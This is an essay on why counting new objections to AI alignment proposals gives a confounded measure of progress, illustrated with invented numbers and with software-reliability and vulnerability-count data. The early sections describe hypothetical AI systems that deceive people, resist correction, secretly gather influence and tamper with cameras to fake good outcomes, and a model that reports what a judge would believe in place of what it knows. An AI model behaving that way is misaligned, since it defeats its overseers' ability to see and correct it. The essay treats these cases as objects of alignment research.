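# Why the rate of new objections to alignment proposals is a confounded measure of progress

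## Counting objections to alignment proposals, and what the count is made of

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. Much of the field's theoretical work consists of alignment proposals. Each proposal describes a method for achieving this in an advanced AI system, such as a way of training it or of checking its plans before it carries them out. Other researchers then look for reasons why the method would fail. An objection is a stated reason of this kind, and it may be an argument, a counterexample or an experimental result.

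An objection is different from a flaw. A flaw is a way the proposal would fail, whether or not anyone has found it. Some flaws never become objections, because nobody notices them or because the person who does keeps quiet, and some objections describe no flaw. We can directly count only the objections.

Researchers usually answer an objection to their proposal by revising it, and then the search for flaws begins again. This is the break-and-patch cycle. Work on a proposal converges if successive revisions leave fewer and less serious flaws. The objection rate is the number of new objections published in a given period, either against one proposal or across the whole field. Because the remaining flaws can't be observed directly, it is natural to look for signs of convergence in the objection rate.

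### A proposal, an objection and a repair

In *My research methodology*, the alignment theorist Paul Christiano (2021) describes his work as alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm goes badly wrong. He most wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

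His first example is training on human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. They show the predicted videos to people, who judge how good each future looks, and train a second model to predict those judgements. The system then searches for plans whose predicted videos the second model scores highly.

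The objection is that the predictive model may capture far more about the world than the human judges do. Some plans would then gain influence in ways that the model represents but that no judge could spot in a video. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fake future, which can look better than any achievable one. A search for high-scoring videos would therefore favour a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video. Christiano needs only a story that contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He does not claim that this would certainly happen, or to know when it would.

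One repair gives the judges AI assistants, which could point out consequences of a plan that a person would miss. Iterated amplification and debate are two well-known proposals of this kind. Christiano then objects to all such proposals. A model trained on video will also come to predict events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer. The process that finds such a model is too complex to divide among assistants, so they cannot get at the off-screen facts, and the camera trick still works.

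A further repair, imitative generalization, searches only among models of the world that a person could understand with help. Christiano tried to counter it with a more exotic story, in which the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. The story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then rebuilt the story around a model that is less detailed but still alien to people, and concluded that this version could probably happen.

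Even in this short history, proposals and objections are hard to count. There are three proposals and at least three objections, or four if the failed story about atoms gets its own entry. In a comment under the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said the objection to amplification seemed to him mostly a clearer and more general statement of a difficulty people had raised around 2016, about translating between languages with the help of people who know only one of them. It would still count as new in a tally by publication date. Christiano replied that he saw no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. On that view, whether the history contains three proposals or three versions of one proposal is partly a matter of taste.

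### Builder and Breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the same two tasks to two characters in an imaginary dialogue. A Builder proposes a training method, a Breaker describes a case in which it fails, and the Builder tries again. The report starts from the camera problem. If somebody tampers with the cameras, the predictive model may well contain information about the tampering, and the question is how to get it out. In announcing the report, ARC said its main contribution was the many approaches it presents, along with a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

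The Breaker's best-known counterexample concerns a system that developers train to answer questions about the world by rewarding the answers that people judge correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two possible results as a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Wherever the judges can see everything that matters, both give the same answers, so the rewards do not distinguish between them. They give different answers when the judges are missing something that matters, and those are the cases for which people wanted the system.

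*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) has since proved an impossibility result that, under its assumptions, applies even if feedback during training is perfect. A plain tally would count this result as one objection, the same as a counterexample to a single training trick.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, treats the dialogue as a cooperative game in which both players map the space of possible proposals. The Breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and the Builder guards against missing one that would work. Demski thinks a good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the Breaker can raise only a "fiddly technical objection" to an informal sketch, Demski takes that as a good sign, because a Breaker who thought the whole idea doomed should have produced something more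 damaging. The game therefore has an early phase, in which plans and objections are both informal, and a late phase, in which both are formal.

Christiano similarly observes of his own work that as an algorithm becomes more concrete, it becomes easier to tell a story about how it fails. Together, the two remarks suggest that a proposal might draw more objections as it matures simply because there is more detail to object to. However, Demski also allows for a case in which a Breaker senses that the whole plan is doomed but can describe only small technical faults.

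### From the count to a conclusion

People are tempted to judge progress on alignment by the rate of new objections. They may conclude from a steady flow that proposals are not getting better and the field is not converging, or, if new objections become rare, that few flaws remain and the problem is nearly solved. Few authors make this argument explicitly, and neither Christiano nor Demski relies on it. It still matters because people who must decide whether to wait before giving AI systems more authority will want to know how close alignment is to a solution, and the flow of objections is one of the few signs outsiders can see.

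Christiano's own test comes closest to using the objection rate as a measure. He is looking for an algorithm, competitive with ordinary machine learning, about which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding one. The test requires an objection rate of zero, but a year without objections counts only if people were trying to find them. He hopes for convincing arguments together with "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story". Even then, he expects that experiments might turn up failures that the theory did not predict.

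Christiano doesn't support a pessimistic reading of the count either. In the same post, he explains why he had become more hopeful over the previous ten years, citing a chain of ideas that ends with imitative generalization, which he saw as a plausible way past the big remaining limitation of amplification. Someone who tallied broken proposals over that decade might have seen only repeated failures in the work that he counted as progress. He also chose worst-case analysis partly for its speed, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. A field that adopts this method will produce many objections whether or not it is making progress.

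Objections to alignment proposals can be counted in three ways. Someone may track a single proposal over time to see whether new objections are becoming rarer, compare two proposals in the same year and prefer the one with fewer objections, or add up all the objections in the field. The field total can hold steady while each individual proposal improves, because every new proposal introduces new flaws. None of the three counts comes with a base rate, a figure for how often objections are raised against comparable designs, so it is hard to say whether seven a year is a lot.

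### Building the count from its parts

A simple model shows what goes into the count of objections. Suppose a proposal has one undiscovered flaw, and each researcher-year of review has the same small chance, b, of finding it. If b = 0.01, one researcher-year misses the flaw with a probability of about 0.99, and two miss it with a probability of about 0.99 × 0.99. After E researcher-years, the probability that reviewers have missed the flaw is about e^(−bE), and the probability that they have found it is about 1 − e^(−bE).

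E is the review effort, the skilled time spent looking for flaws in this one proposal. It equals the field's total reviewing time multiplied by the proposal's share of it. If the field spends 200 researcher-years on review and this proposal gets a tenth of them, E is 20 researcher-years.

Now let the proposal contain F flaws of this kind. On average reviewers will find F × (1 − e^(−bE)) of them in the year. Only some of these finds reach the public, because a reviewer may tell the authors privately, run out of time or see nothing to gain from writing the point up. Let p be the publication probability, the chance that a flaw someone has found becomes a public objection. Then:

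expected published objections in a year = F × (1 − e^(−bE)) × p

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves. In every row b is 0.01, so reviewers would need about 69 researcher-years to find half the flaws.

| | Flaws (F) | Review effort (E) | Publication probability (p) | Flaws found | Objections published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
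| A later year | 20 | 60 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| A quiet year | 40 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

In year one, reviewers have an 18% chance of finding each flaw. They find about seven of the forty and publish half of those, or 3.6. By the later year, the authors have reduced the flaws to twenty, but three times as many researcher-years go into review, and reviewers publish 80% of the flaws they find. They therefore publish about 7.2 objections, twice as many as in year one, even though there are half as many flaws to find.

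Fewer flaws alone would have cut the count from 3.6 to 1.8. Tripling the effort multiplies that by only about 2.5, because some of the extra reviewers find the same flaws, and brings it to 4.5. The higher publication probability multiplies it by another 1.6, to 7.2. An observer who saw only the two totals could conclude that the proposal was getting worse, when it had lost half its flaws.

The quiet year shows the opposite mistake. The authors have revised the proposal, but their repairs introduced as many flaws as they removed, so F is still 40. Most reviewers have moved to other work, and the few who remain see less reason to publish. The count therefore drops by two thirds, from 3.6 to 1.2, even though the proposal is no better.

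The count can fall even if effort and publishing habits stay the same. Suppose the authors never repair anything. All forty flaws remain, but the seven that reviewers found in the first year cannot produce new objections in the second. If reviewers ignore the flaws they already know, the yearly count goes 3.6, 3.0, 2.4, and keeps shrinking by 18% a year. The sequence is the same if the authors repair every flaw as soon as a reviewer finds it. One would therefore expect a falling count of new objections both from a proposal that is improving and from one that its authors have abandoned but people still read.

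The same method gives the total for a hypothetical field with three live proposals. Each proposal starts with 40 flaws and gets 20 researcher-years of review a year, and p stays at 0.5. The authors repair every flaw that reviewers find, published or not. Each year the oldest proposal drops out of discussion and a new one replaces it. The newest proposal draws 3.6 objections a year, the second-year proposal 3.0 and the third-year proposal 2.4, so the field total stays at about 9 a year indefinitely. Every proposal improves for as long as anyone works on it. Whether the field as a whole makes progress depends on whether each new proposal starts with fewer flaws than its predecessors did, which the example leaves out.

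### Where the model comes from

The formula, apart from p, is an old one in software engineering, where testers face much the same problem. They can count the bugs they have found and want to know how many are left. Software engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the design, from a failure, which occurs when an input triggers the fault and the program departs from its specification.

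*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) traces this line of models back to one that Jelinski and Moranda developed in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes one, without adding new faults. The failure rate is then proportional to the number of faults left. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) treats failures as random events whose expected rate changes over time. In Pai's notation, the expected number of failures by time t is N(1 − e^(−φt)), where φ is the rate at which any one fault causes a failure. Replacing N with F, φ with b and time with review effort gives the number of flaws found under the model above.

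Replacing time with effort is the important step, and software engineers took it early. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, John Musa of Bell Laboratories points out that the first models treated failures as a function of calendar time, although the stress that makes a program fail depends on how long the program runs. Musa's model therefore uses execution time, measured in hours of processor use, and he reports extensive tests of it on more than 20 software systems.

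*An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huang, Kuo and Lyu, 2007) comes closer still to the E in the formula, because it lets testing effort rise and fall over a project. It notes that many published models either assume constant effort or leave effort out. In one of its data sets, testers of a large database application removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, using 47.65 hours of processor time. In another, from Tandem Computers, testers removed 100 faults in 20 weeks, using 10,000 hours. Testers on the first project removed about three and a half times as many faults per week as those on the second, but nearly 700 times as many per hour of processor time. The gap between these ratios shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result. The second ratio should not be taken as a comparison of quality, because the programs were very different and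 the Tandem figures were transformed to protect confidentiality.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that some of the original faults will stay undetected however long the testing period lasts, because the total effort on a project is finite and testers find no more faults once it runs out. The same applies to any review.

Applying the model to alignment takes some care. A test team logs its failures and hours, but people who read alignment proposals do not usually record how long they spent looking for problems. The log is also meant to include every failure, so the software models do not need a publication probability. A program also has a specification. Musa defines a failure as an unacceptable departure from proper operation and leaves the customer to define "unacceptable", but alignment proposals have no such customer. Christiano told Shah that he regards a failure story as plausible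 until someone proves it implausible, which he called a pretty low bar. Another commenter pointed out that the whole method becomes stricter or laxer depending on where that bar is set.

### Why one count fits many different proposals

Suppose we know only that a proposal drew 3.6 objections last year. The formula then gives one equation with four unknowns, so different combinations of values fit the count equally well. The proposal could have forty flaws, 20 researcher-years of review and a publication probability of 0.5. It could also have ten flaws, 60 researcher-years and a probability of 0.8, or it could be an obscure proposal with two hundred flaws, less than four researcher-years and a probability of 0.5.

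Knowing E and p narrows the range but still leaves more than one possibility. With 20 researcher-years and p = 0.5, the same 3.6 objections could come from forty flaws with b at 0.01 or from eighty flaws that are about half as easy to find. Telling these apart requires at least a series of counts, a record of the effort behind each, and some statistical analysis.

Chance also affects the counts. If yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, as Goel and Okumoto assumed for software failures, a proposal with an expected count of 3.6 will still draw seven or more objections in roughly 7% of years, so a single doubling might be due to chance alone.

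The influences on the count distort it in different ways and need different remedies. A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things being compared and distorts the apparent relation between them. The obvious one is growth of the field, because with more researchers, more people repair proposals, which lowers F, and more people search them for flaws, which raises the count. With effort held fixed, fewer flaws would mean fewer objections, but in a growing field the two can move in opposite directions. In comparisons between two proposals from the same year, prominence can also be a confounder, since a well-known proposal may attract both more repair work and more critics. The remedy for a confounder is to measure it and compare like with like, for example by counting objections per researcher-year.

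Publication works differently. It acts as a filter between the flaws that people find and the objections that others get to read, which makes it a selection effect: a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely to be observed than others. Proposals go through a filter as well. A fatal objection, one that no revision can answer while keeping the proposal's central idea, may lead the authors to drop the proposal, after which it collects few further objections. The proposals still under discussion are the ones that escaped that fate, and the ones nobody reads have a perfect record. Dividing by effort does nothing about missing objections. For that, somebody has to estimate how many flaws reviewers found and did not publish. (If the filter loosens as the field grows, say because new journals appear, then p becomes a confounder in comparisons over time too.)

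The tally can also be wrong because of how objections are counted. For example, someone who misses the link between the 2016 version of the amplification objection and the later one will record two objections where Shah saw essentially one. Objections that recur in every version of a proposal raise the same problem on a larger scale. The total will also shift if people change what they accept as a plausible failure story, even if no proposal changes. Applying the same clear counting rules to every year would remove much of this error.

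### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Software researchers usually make the same assumption, which Kuo, Huang and Lyu (2001) examined in *Framework for Modeling Software Reliability, Using Various Testing-Efforts and Fault-Detection Rates* by estimating the rate at which testers found faults, per unit of effort, in a range of real projects. The rate was roughly constant in some projects, rose in others as testers became more skilled, and fell in others because testers found the easy faults first.

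The number of new objections can fall sharply while many flaws remain. Suppose that a proposal has twenty flaws that are easy to find (b = 0.05) and twenty that are very hard to find (b = 0.002), that it gets 20 researcher-years of review each year, and that each flaw is repaired as soon as it is found. Reviewers find about 13.4 flaws in the first year, 5.4 in the second and 2.4 in the third, a drop of 82% from the first year to the third. Yet at the start of the third year the proposal still has 21 of its original 40 flaws, nearly all of them hard to find. Someone who fitted the simple formula to those three yearly counts would conclude that hardly any were left.

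Flaws are also correlated. Demski notes that one counterexample often suggests more like it, and the human simulator breaks a whole class of training methods. So objections are likely to arrive in bursts, with a long gap and then several variations on one idea within a few months. Real counts will therefore vary more than the Poisson figure above allows. Repairs may also come in bursts, if one good idea fixes a whole family of flaws.

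Finally, the model assumes that every published objection describes a real flaw. Christiano's first story about atoms did not, and he found that out only because he went back and checked it. A commenter on Demski's post thinks that builder-breaker reasoning itself pushes researchers to treat speculative dangers as settled, so that they give up on simple approaches that an experiment might have vindicated. Demski answers that the Builder is free to run the experiment. If the commenter is even partly right, anyone using the total to estimate flaws should first subtract some of the published objections. If one in four published objections were false, for instance, the later year's 7.2 genuine objections would appear in the literature as 9.6.

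## How the number of researchers drives the number of objections

When more people work on alignment, more of them look for flaws in each other's proposals, so the number of published objections usually goes up whether or not the proposals have changed. But twice as many reviewers will usually find fewer than twice as many flaws in a given proposal. How many fewer depends on what kinds of flaws it has and who the extra reviewers are.

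### Diminishing returns to search

A fuzzer is a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software and records which ones make it crash. Software testers who use one can measure their effort precisely by counting the inputs.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time that two widely used fuzzers had spent on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time. In a test on 25 programs, 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to expose the flaws that one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But each additional flaw required a larger increase in machines than the one before it. Going from four machines to eight exposed about as many additional flaws as going from 64 to 128.

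In their imaginary example, a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines multiplies them by a hundred and finds five more. After it fixes those, someone with 250 million machines, a hundred times as many again, would find at most about five more.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by compressing the time scale of recorded runs. This treats the extra machines as perfectly coordinated, so the estimate of how many are needed is, if anything, too low. The flaws in the 25-program test were also already known, and much of the other evidence concerns how much of a program's code a fuzzer reaches. Reviewers of alignment proposals differ from fuzzers because they learn as they go and read one another's work. The curve is therefore a guide to the general shape of the relationship in alignment, but not to its exact slope.

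Böhme and Falk explain the shape by comparing fuzzing to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. The common colours turn up quickly, and after that most draws repeat a colour already seen. The formula in the previous section treats all colours as equally common, which means all flaws are equally easy to find. The table compares that assumption with one in which flaws differ widely. Both invented proposals have 40 flaws. In the middle column every flaw has b = 0.01, where b is the chance of finding it in one researcher-year. In the right-hand column ten flaws have b = 0.1, ten have 0.01, ten have 0.001 and ten have 0.0001.

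| Review effort (researcher-years) | Flaws found, all equally hard | Flaws found, difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| 40 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 80 | 22.0 | 16.4 |
| 160 | 31.9 | 19.6 |
| 320 | 38.4 | 22.6 |
| 640 | 39.9 | 25.3 |

In the right-hand column, each doubling of effort adds about three flaws, the same pattern as in the fuzzing data. Going from 20 to 40 researcher-years raises the number of flaws found by 82% when all flaws are equally hard to find, but by only 27% when their difficulty varies.

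Much of the lost effort goes into finding the same flaws again. Suppose two teams each spend 20 researcher-years on the proposal with flaws of varying difficulty, without talking to each other. Each team finds 10.7 flaws on average, but both find 7.8 of the same flaws, so together they find only 13.5. In one software experiment, researchers ran eight fuzzers on the program JasPer more than 15,000 times in total and found only 77 distinct coding mistakes.

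Repeated finds inflate an objection count unless whoever is counting removes the duplicates. If both teams publish and nobody notices the overlap, the count is 21.4, twice what one team would have produced. A count that includes duplicates can therefore rise in proportion to the number of reviewers even though the number of distinct flaws found barely increases.

Böhme and Falk's result holds when new researchers search the way existing ones do, but they may search differently, especially if they come from another discipline. Suppose the newcomers in the second example know a subject that the existing reviewers don't, which makes the ten flaws with b = 0.001 easy for them to find, with b = 0.1. Their 20 researcher-years would then turn up about 8.5 of these flaws that nobody had found, whereas another 20 from the existing reviewers would add only about 2.9 new flaws of any kind. A field that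 has recently hired people from a new background could therefore see a burst of objections to old proposals. This would show that its earlier reviewers had been missing the same kinds of flaws, but it would be little evidence of whether recent revisions had made the proposals worse.

Diminishing returns apply to each proposal separately. New researchers write proposals as well as criticising them. If the numbers of researchers and live proposals both double, each proposal gets as much review as before, and the total number of objections roughly doubles. The total can therefore grow in proportion to the field even when extra effort on any single proposal yields very few new objections.

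### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public headcount, estimates that there were about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2025, up from his earlier estimate of about 300 in 2022. "Technical AI safety" covers more than alignment proposals. It also includes, for example, securing AI systems and testing what they can do.

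He listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time researchers in each. The 2025 list has 67 active organisations with 604 researchers between them. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

The headline doubling compares totals produced by two different methods. For past years, the 2025 analysis assumes that each organisation always had as many researchers as it has now. The organisations in its table that existed by 2022 add up to 386 researchers for that year, which makes the growth to 604 an increase of 56%. The earlier estimate, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, also included about 80 independent, academic and training-programme researchers under "Other", so the two totals do not cover quite the same people. The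 figures are consistent with growth of about 50% to 100%.

The model assumes that each organization's staff stayed constant, which overstates the number of researchers in early years. For example, it counts 30 researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from its founding in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI then, compared with the model's estimate of about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

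Other criticisms suggest that the current total is too low. An academic researcher pointed out that the figure covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that a lot of safety research happens elsewhere. He also said that his own research centre had about 18 technical researchers, not the ten listed. McAleese accepted that his total is a proxy. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the current number might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and switched to the constant-staff assumption, which by itself raises past figures. An undercount would matter less for the trend if it were about the same proportion every year, but nobody has shown that it is.

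Suppose one of the invented proposals in the table got 20 researcher-years of review in 2022 and kept the same share of the field's time. Headcount growth of 56% to 100% would raise the number of flaws found in it by 18% to 82%. Most of that range comes from not knowing how the difficulty of the proposal's flaws varies, so a more accurate headcount alone would not narrow it much.

The share of the field's time that goes to any one proposal may also have changed. In McAleese's table, the largest categories in 2025 are interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), the safety of language models, and a miscellaneous group. Only 12 of the 604 active researchers are at organisations he labels as doing theoretical safety research or agent foundations, the categories closest to the work on proposals described in the previous section. People in other categories also read and criticise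 proposals, but a few arrivals or departures among the theorists could affect the objection count more than several hundred new hires elsewhere.

The usual historical source for publications is *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), which collected and analysed the field's existing literature. It reports that output grew from under 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. In McAleese's table, the organisations that account for 386 researchers in 2022 account for 110 in 2017, a 3.5-fold increase. Even if the true 2017 figure was only half as large, the growth factor for publications would still be about three times that for researchers.

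One likely reason is that the Alignment Forum, where researchers post their work online, opened only in 2018. Posting there takes much less time than writing a conference paper, so people may have begun to write up ideas, including objections, that they would earlier have mentioned to a colleague. A few authors also wrote many of the articles. The data also miss some work, and Kirchner and colleagues attribute an apparent fall in preprints after 2019 to how they collected them.

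Publishing has grown rapidly across AI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 2,445 accepted papers at five large conferences in 2017 and nearly 19,800 in 2025, an average increase of about 30% a year. It mentions investment, a larger research community and easier access to publishing as likely causes, none of which depends on whether alignment proposals are getting better.

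New reviewers may be much less experienced than current ones. By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, more than three times the 604 researchers on McAleese's list. Many fellows are junior, and the field is short of senior researchers to supervise them. Counting every fellow as a full researcher would overstate the skilled time available for review, and senior researchers will spend some time teaching that they might have spent reading proposals.

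### Software vulnerabilities as a precedent

Security researchers have faced the same problem with software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could let somebody do something they shouldn't be able to do. Public databases have recorded vulnerabilities for decades. The best known, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each entry an identifier. Journalists and companies regularly count the entries to argue that security is improving or declining, or that one product is safer than another.

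Two people who maintained such databases explained why this goes wrong. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, describe four kinds of bias:

- Selection bias comes from which software researchers choose to examine and which kinds of flaw they look for. It also comes from which sources a database monitors.
- Publication bias comes from what researchers and databases decide to make public.
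- Abstraction bias comes from how people divide findings into entries. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier while another gives them ten.
- Measurement bias comes from mistakes in checking or describing a flaw, such as failing to confirm that it exists or overstating its severity.

All of these have close equivalents in a count of objections. Shah remarked that an apparently new objection mostly restated one from 2016, which is an example of abstraction bias. If Christiano had published his inconsistent story about atoms without checking it, it would have been a measurement error.

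Christey and Martin's examples show that one or two people can sharply increase a count of reported vulnerabilities. In August 2008, one researcher using simple methods caused a large spike in reports of flaws involving symbolic links, which are shortcuts from one file to another. The spike stood out against ten years of data. It is far more likely that the flaws already existed and someone finally looked for them than that programmers all introduced them that summer. From 2012, two researchers similarly caused a huge spike in reports about a single product and became two of the most prolific reporters of vulnerabilities anywhere.

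The number of new objections can also fall because a researcher stops publishing them. A well-known researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems stopped disclosing them because keeping them private gave his new business an advantage. This would have lowered the public count of new flaws, although the systems had not become any safer. The alignment field is small enough for the same thing to happen. If one person wrote a third of the objections to a proposal and then changed jobs, the number of new objections could fall by a third.

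More recent totals have the same problems on a larger scale. The CVE programme published 48,175 entries in 2025. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026) explains why this doesn't mean that people discovered that many vulnerabilities that year. An entry published in 2025 may describe a flaw that somebody disclosed earlier, and the programme doesn't record disclosure dates. Different people may also count the same report as one flaw or two. Some researchers deliberately collect identifiers by requesting separate ones for nearly identical copies of a program. VulnDB, a database that covers every CVE entry and many flaws without one, tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities over the same period, about 4,000 fewer. It also marked 311 of the year's disclosures as not being vulnerabilities. The piece began as a draft for Flashpoint, the company behind VulnDB, and Flashpoint has an interest in making its data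 look better than CVE's. But the point about disclosure dates doesn't depend on trusting VulnDB.

The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on who can issue identifiers. In June 2021 the CVE programme gave this right to Wordfence and Patchstack, and the yearly total rose 23%, from 26,235 in 2020 to 32,365 in 2021. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* attributes a noticeable part of the rise to Patchstack alone. In 2022 the total fell by 591.

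The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, comes close to being a natural experiment. Its developers gained the right to issue identifiers in February 2024, and by 2025 they were the third-largest source of entries. Their stated policy is to assign identifiers broadly because "any bug could be a security bug", and they accept that some entries will turn out not to be vulnerabilities. The kernel is decades old, and it suddenly became prominent in the totals after a change in who assigned the identifiers and under what rule, so it is evidence about counting and publication more than about search. The symbolic-link spike is better evidence for the effect of search, because in that case somebody looked more persistently for old kinds of mistake.

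### How hard is the next flaw to find?

In an interview with eWEEK before their 2013 talk, Christey proposed a better measure, which is how hard it is to find a new vulnerability in a product, given how many skilled people are looking and how much labour they need. By this standard, a secure product can have a long list of published flaws, because popular products attract expert researchers. A product with hardly any published flaws may still be insecure, if anyone could find a new one in ten minutes.

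The numbers from the previous section show why researcher-years per new flaw is a better measure than the raw count of objections. If a proposal has 40 undiscovered flaws and each researcher-year has a 1% chance of finding any given one, reviewers will need about 2.5 researcher-years on average to find the next flaw. With 20 flaws they will need about five, and with five flaws about 20. Adding reviewers makes the next discovery come sooner without changing the amount of work it takes, but the raw count rises as soon as they arrive.

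Böhme and Falk's results reveal a weakness in the measure. The next flaw may take a lot of effort to find because few are left, or because current reviewers are bad at spotting the kind that remain. In 2007, someone using the common methods of the time might have concluded that flaws involving symbolic links were rare. Difficulty finding the next flaw is therefore good evidence that the methods already tried will find few more, but weaker evidence that the proposal has few left.

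To use the measure for alignment, someone would also have to record how much work went into looking for objections, including the work of reviewers who found none. Estimating that work and dividing the counts by it is a separate statistical problem.

### Automated researchers

Anyone estimating review effort now has less reason to assume that people do the reviewing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents do a form of alignment research. Four agents first write a survey of the relevant literature. Five more, all powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then try to fix the same alignment failure in parallel. Each agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few possible methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper. After a monitor approves the code, the agent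 trains the target model, and a separate evaluator tests the result on data the agent has not seen. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours, or until performance stops improving.

If all five agents run for the full 48 hours, they put in 240 agent-hours, equal to six 40-hour working weeks. A headcount like McAleese's would include only the people who set up the run. It would also be the same whether a laboratory ran the system once or every week.

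These agents mostly do repair work. They start from a failure that somebody has already described well and try to improve scores on benchmarks for it. That would reduce the number of flaws without necessarily producing any objections. Success at this work does not show that the agents would be good at finding unknown flaws in theoretical proposals. However, if organisations used similar systems to search old proposals for flaws, the number of objections could jump, as reports of symbolic-link flaws did in 2008, with no change in the proposals.

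Five agents also amount to fewer than five independent reviewers, because they run on the same model, read the same survey and see the same leaderboard. Sharing results should stop them from repeating one another's experiments, but it may also lead them to overlook the same things. In the urn comparison, copies of one model draw from the same urn with the same chances, so adding copies would bring the diminishing returns that Böhme and Falk found. A different model, or a human reviewer with an unusual background, might find more in far fewer hours.

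Automated research could also make flaws harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Human research has such errors too, but the paper argues that those in automated research will be harder to identify, partly because a safety assessment of an AI system could rest on a much larger body of work, with hidden correlations between results that look independent. The paper presents this as likely and does not claim to have measured the error rate. If it is right, reviewers would find a smaller share of the flaws per researcher-year in automated work than in human work, and a low objection count would be less reassuring.

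Automated review would be easier to account for than human review in one respect, because a system with a fixed time budget can log every hour. Converting those hours into review effort is harder. If an agent finds flaws as quickly as a skilled researcher, 240 agent-hours equal six weeks of that researcher's time, but if it is a tenth as fast, they equal three days. The agent's speed relative to the researcher's will also differ from one kind of flaw to another, and it will change whenever developers replace the model.

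## Incentives to publish or withhold a critique

Someone who finds a flaw in a proposal must decide whether to write it up. The publication probability p therefore depends on what the finder expects to gain and how much work the writing takes. The same incentives also affect review effort, because people who expect nothing for a critique have less reason to look for flaws.

In a simple example, ten reviewers have each found one flaw. The first would need one day to write it up, the second two days, and so on up to ten. If each thinks a published critique is worth four days' work, four will publish, so p, the share who publish, is 0.4. A prize that raises the value of a critique to eight days' work raises p to 0.8. A tool that halves the writing time has the same effect without changing the reward.

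### Contests

Some contests pay for criticism. In 2022 the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, held a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest with prizes for critiques of the movement's ideas and institutions. (Red teaming means deliberately searching for weaknesses.) A yearly count of such critiques would probably rise in 2022, whether or not the ideas had got worse.

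A contest that pays for proposals can produce objections too. In January and February 2022, ARC ran one on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem from its Builder and Breaker dialogue. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had already described, so the Breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat a winning entry. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

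ARC wrote the list of counterexamples that entrants had to beat, judged the entries, and promised to publish summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples after the deadline. Each entry therefore gave ARC a reason to find an objection, although nobody was paying for objections.

The number of objections the contest added depends on how they are counted. Counting one counterexample per entry gives 197 in two months. But many entries may have failed for reasons ARC had already published. One entrant posted some rough ideas in the LessWrong discussion of *prizes for elk proposals*, and ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered them. If each of the 32 prizewinners needed a new counterexample and no other entry did, the contest added 32 new objections, or fewer if one counterexample defeated several entries.

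Prize money does not guarantee a steady supply of entries. According to a LessWrong page, the earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. The page lists a lack of prestige and the organisers' time as bottlenecks. If each entry had prompted the same number of objections, the last round would have produced a quarter as many as the first.

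### Criticism that stays private

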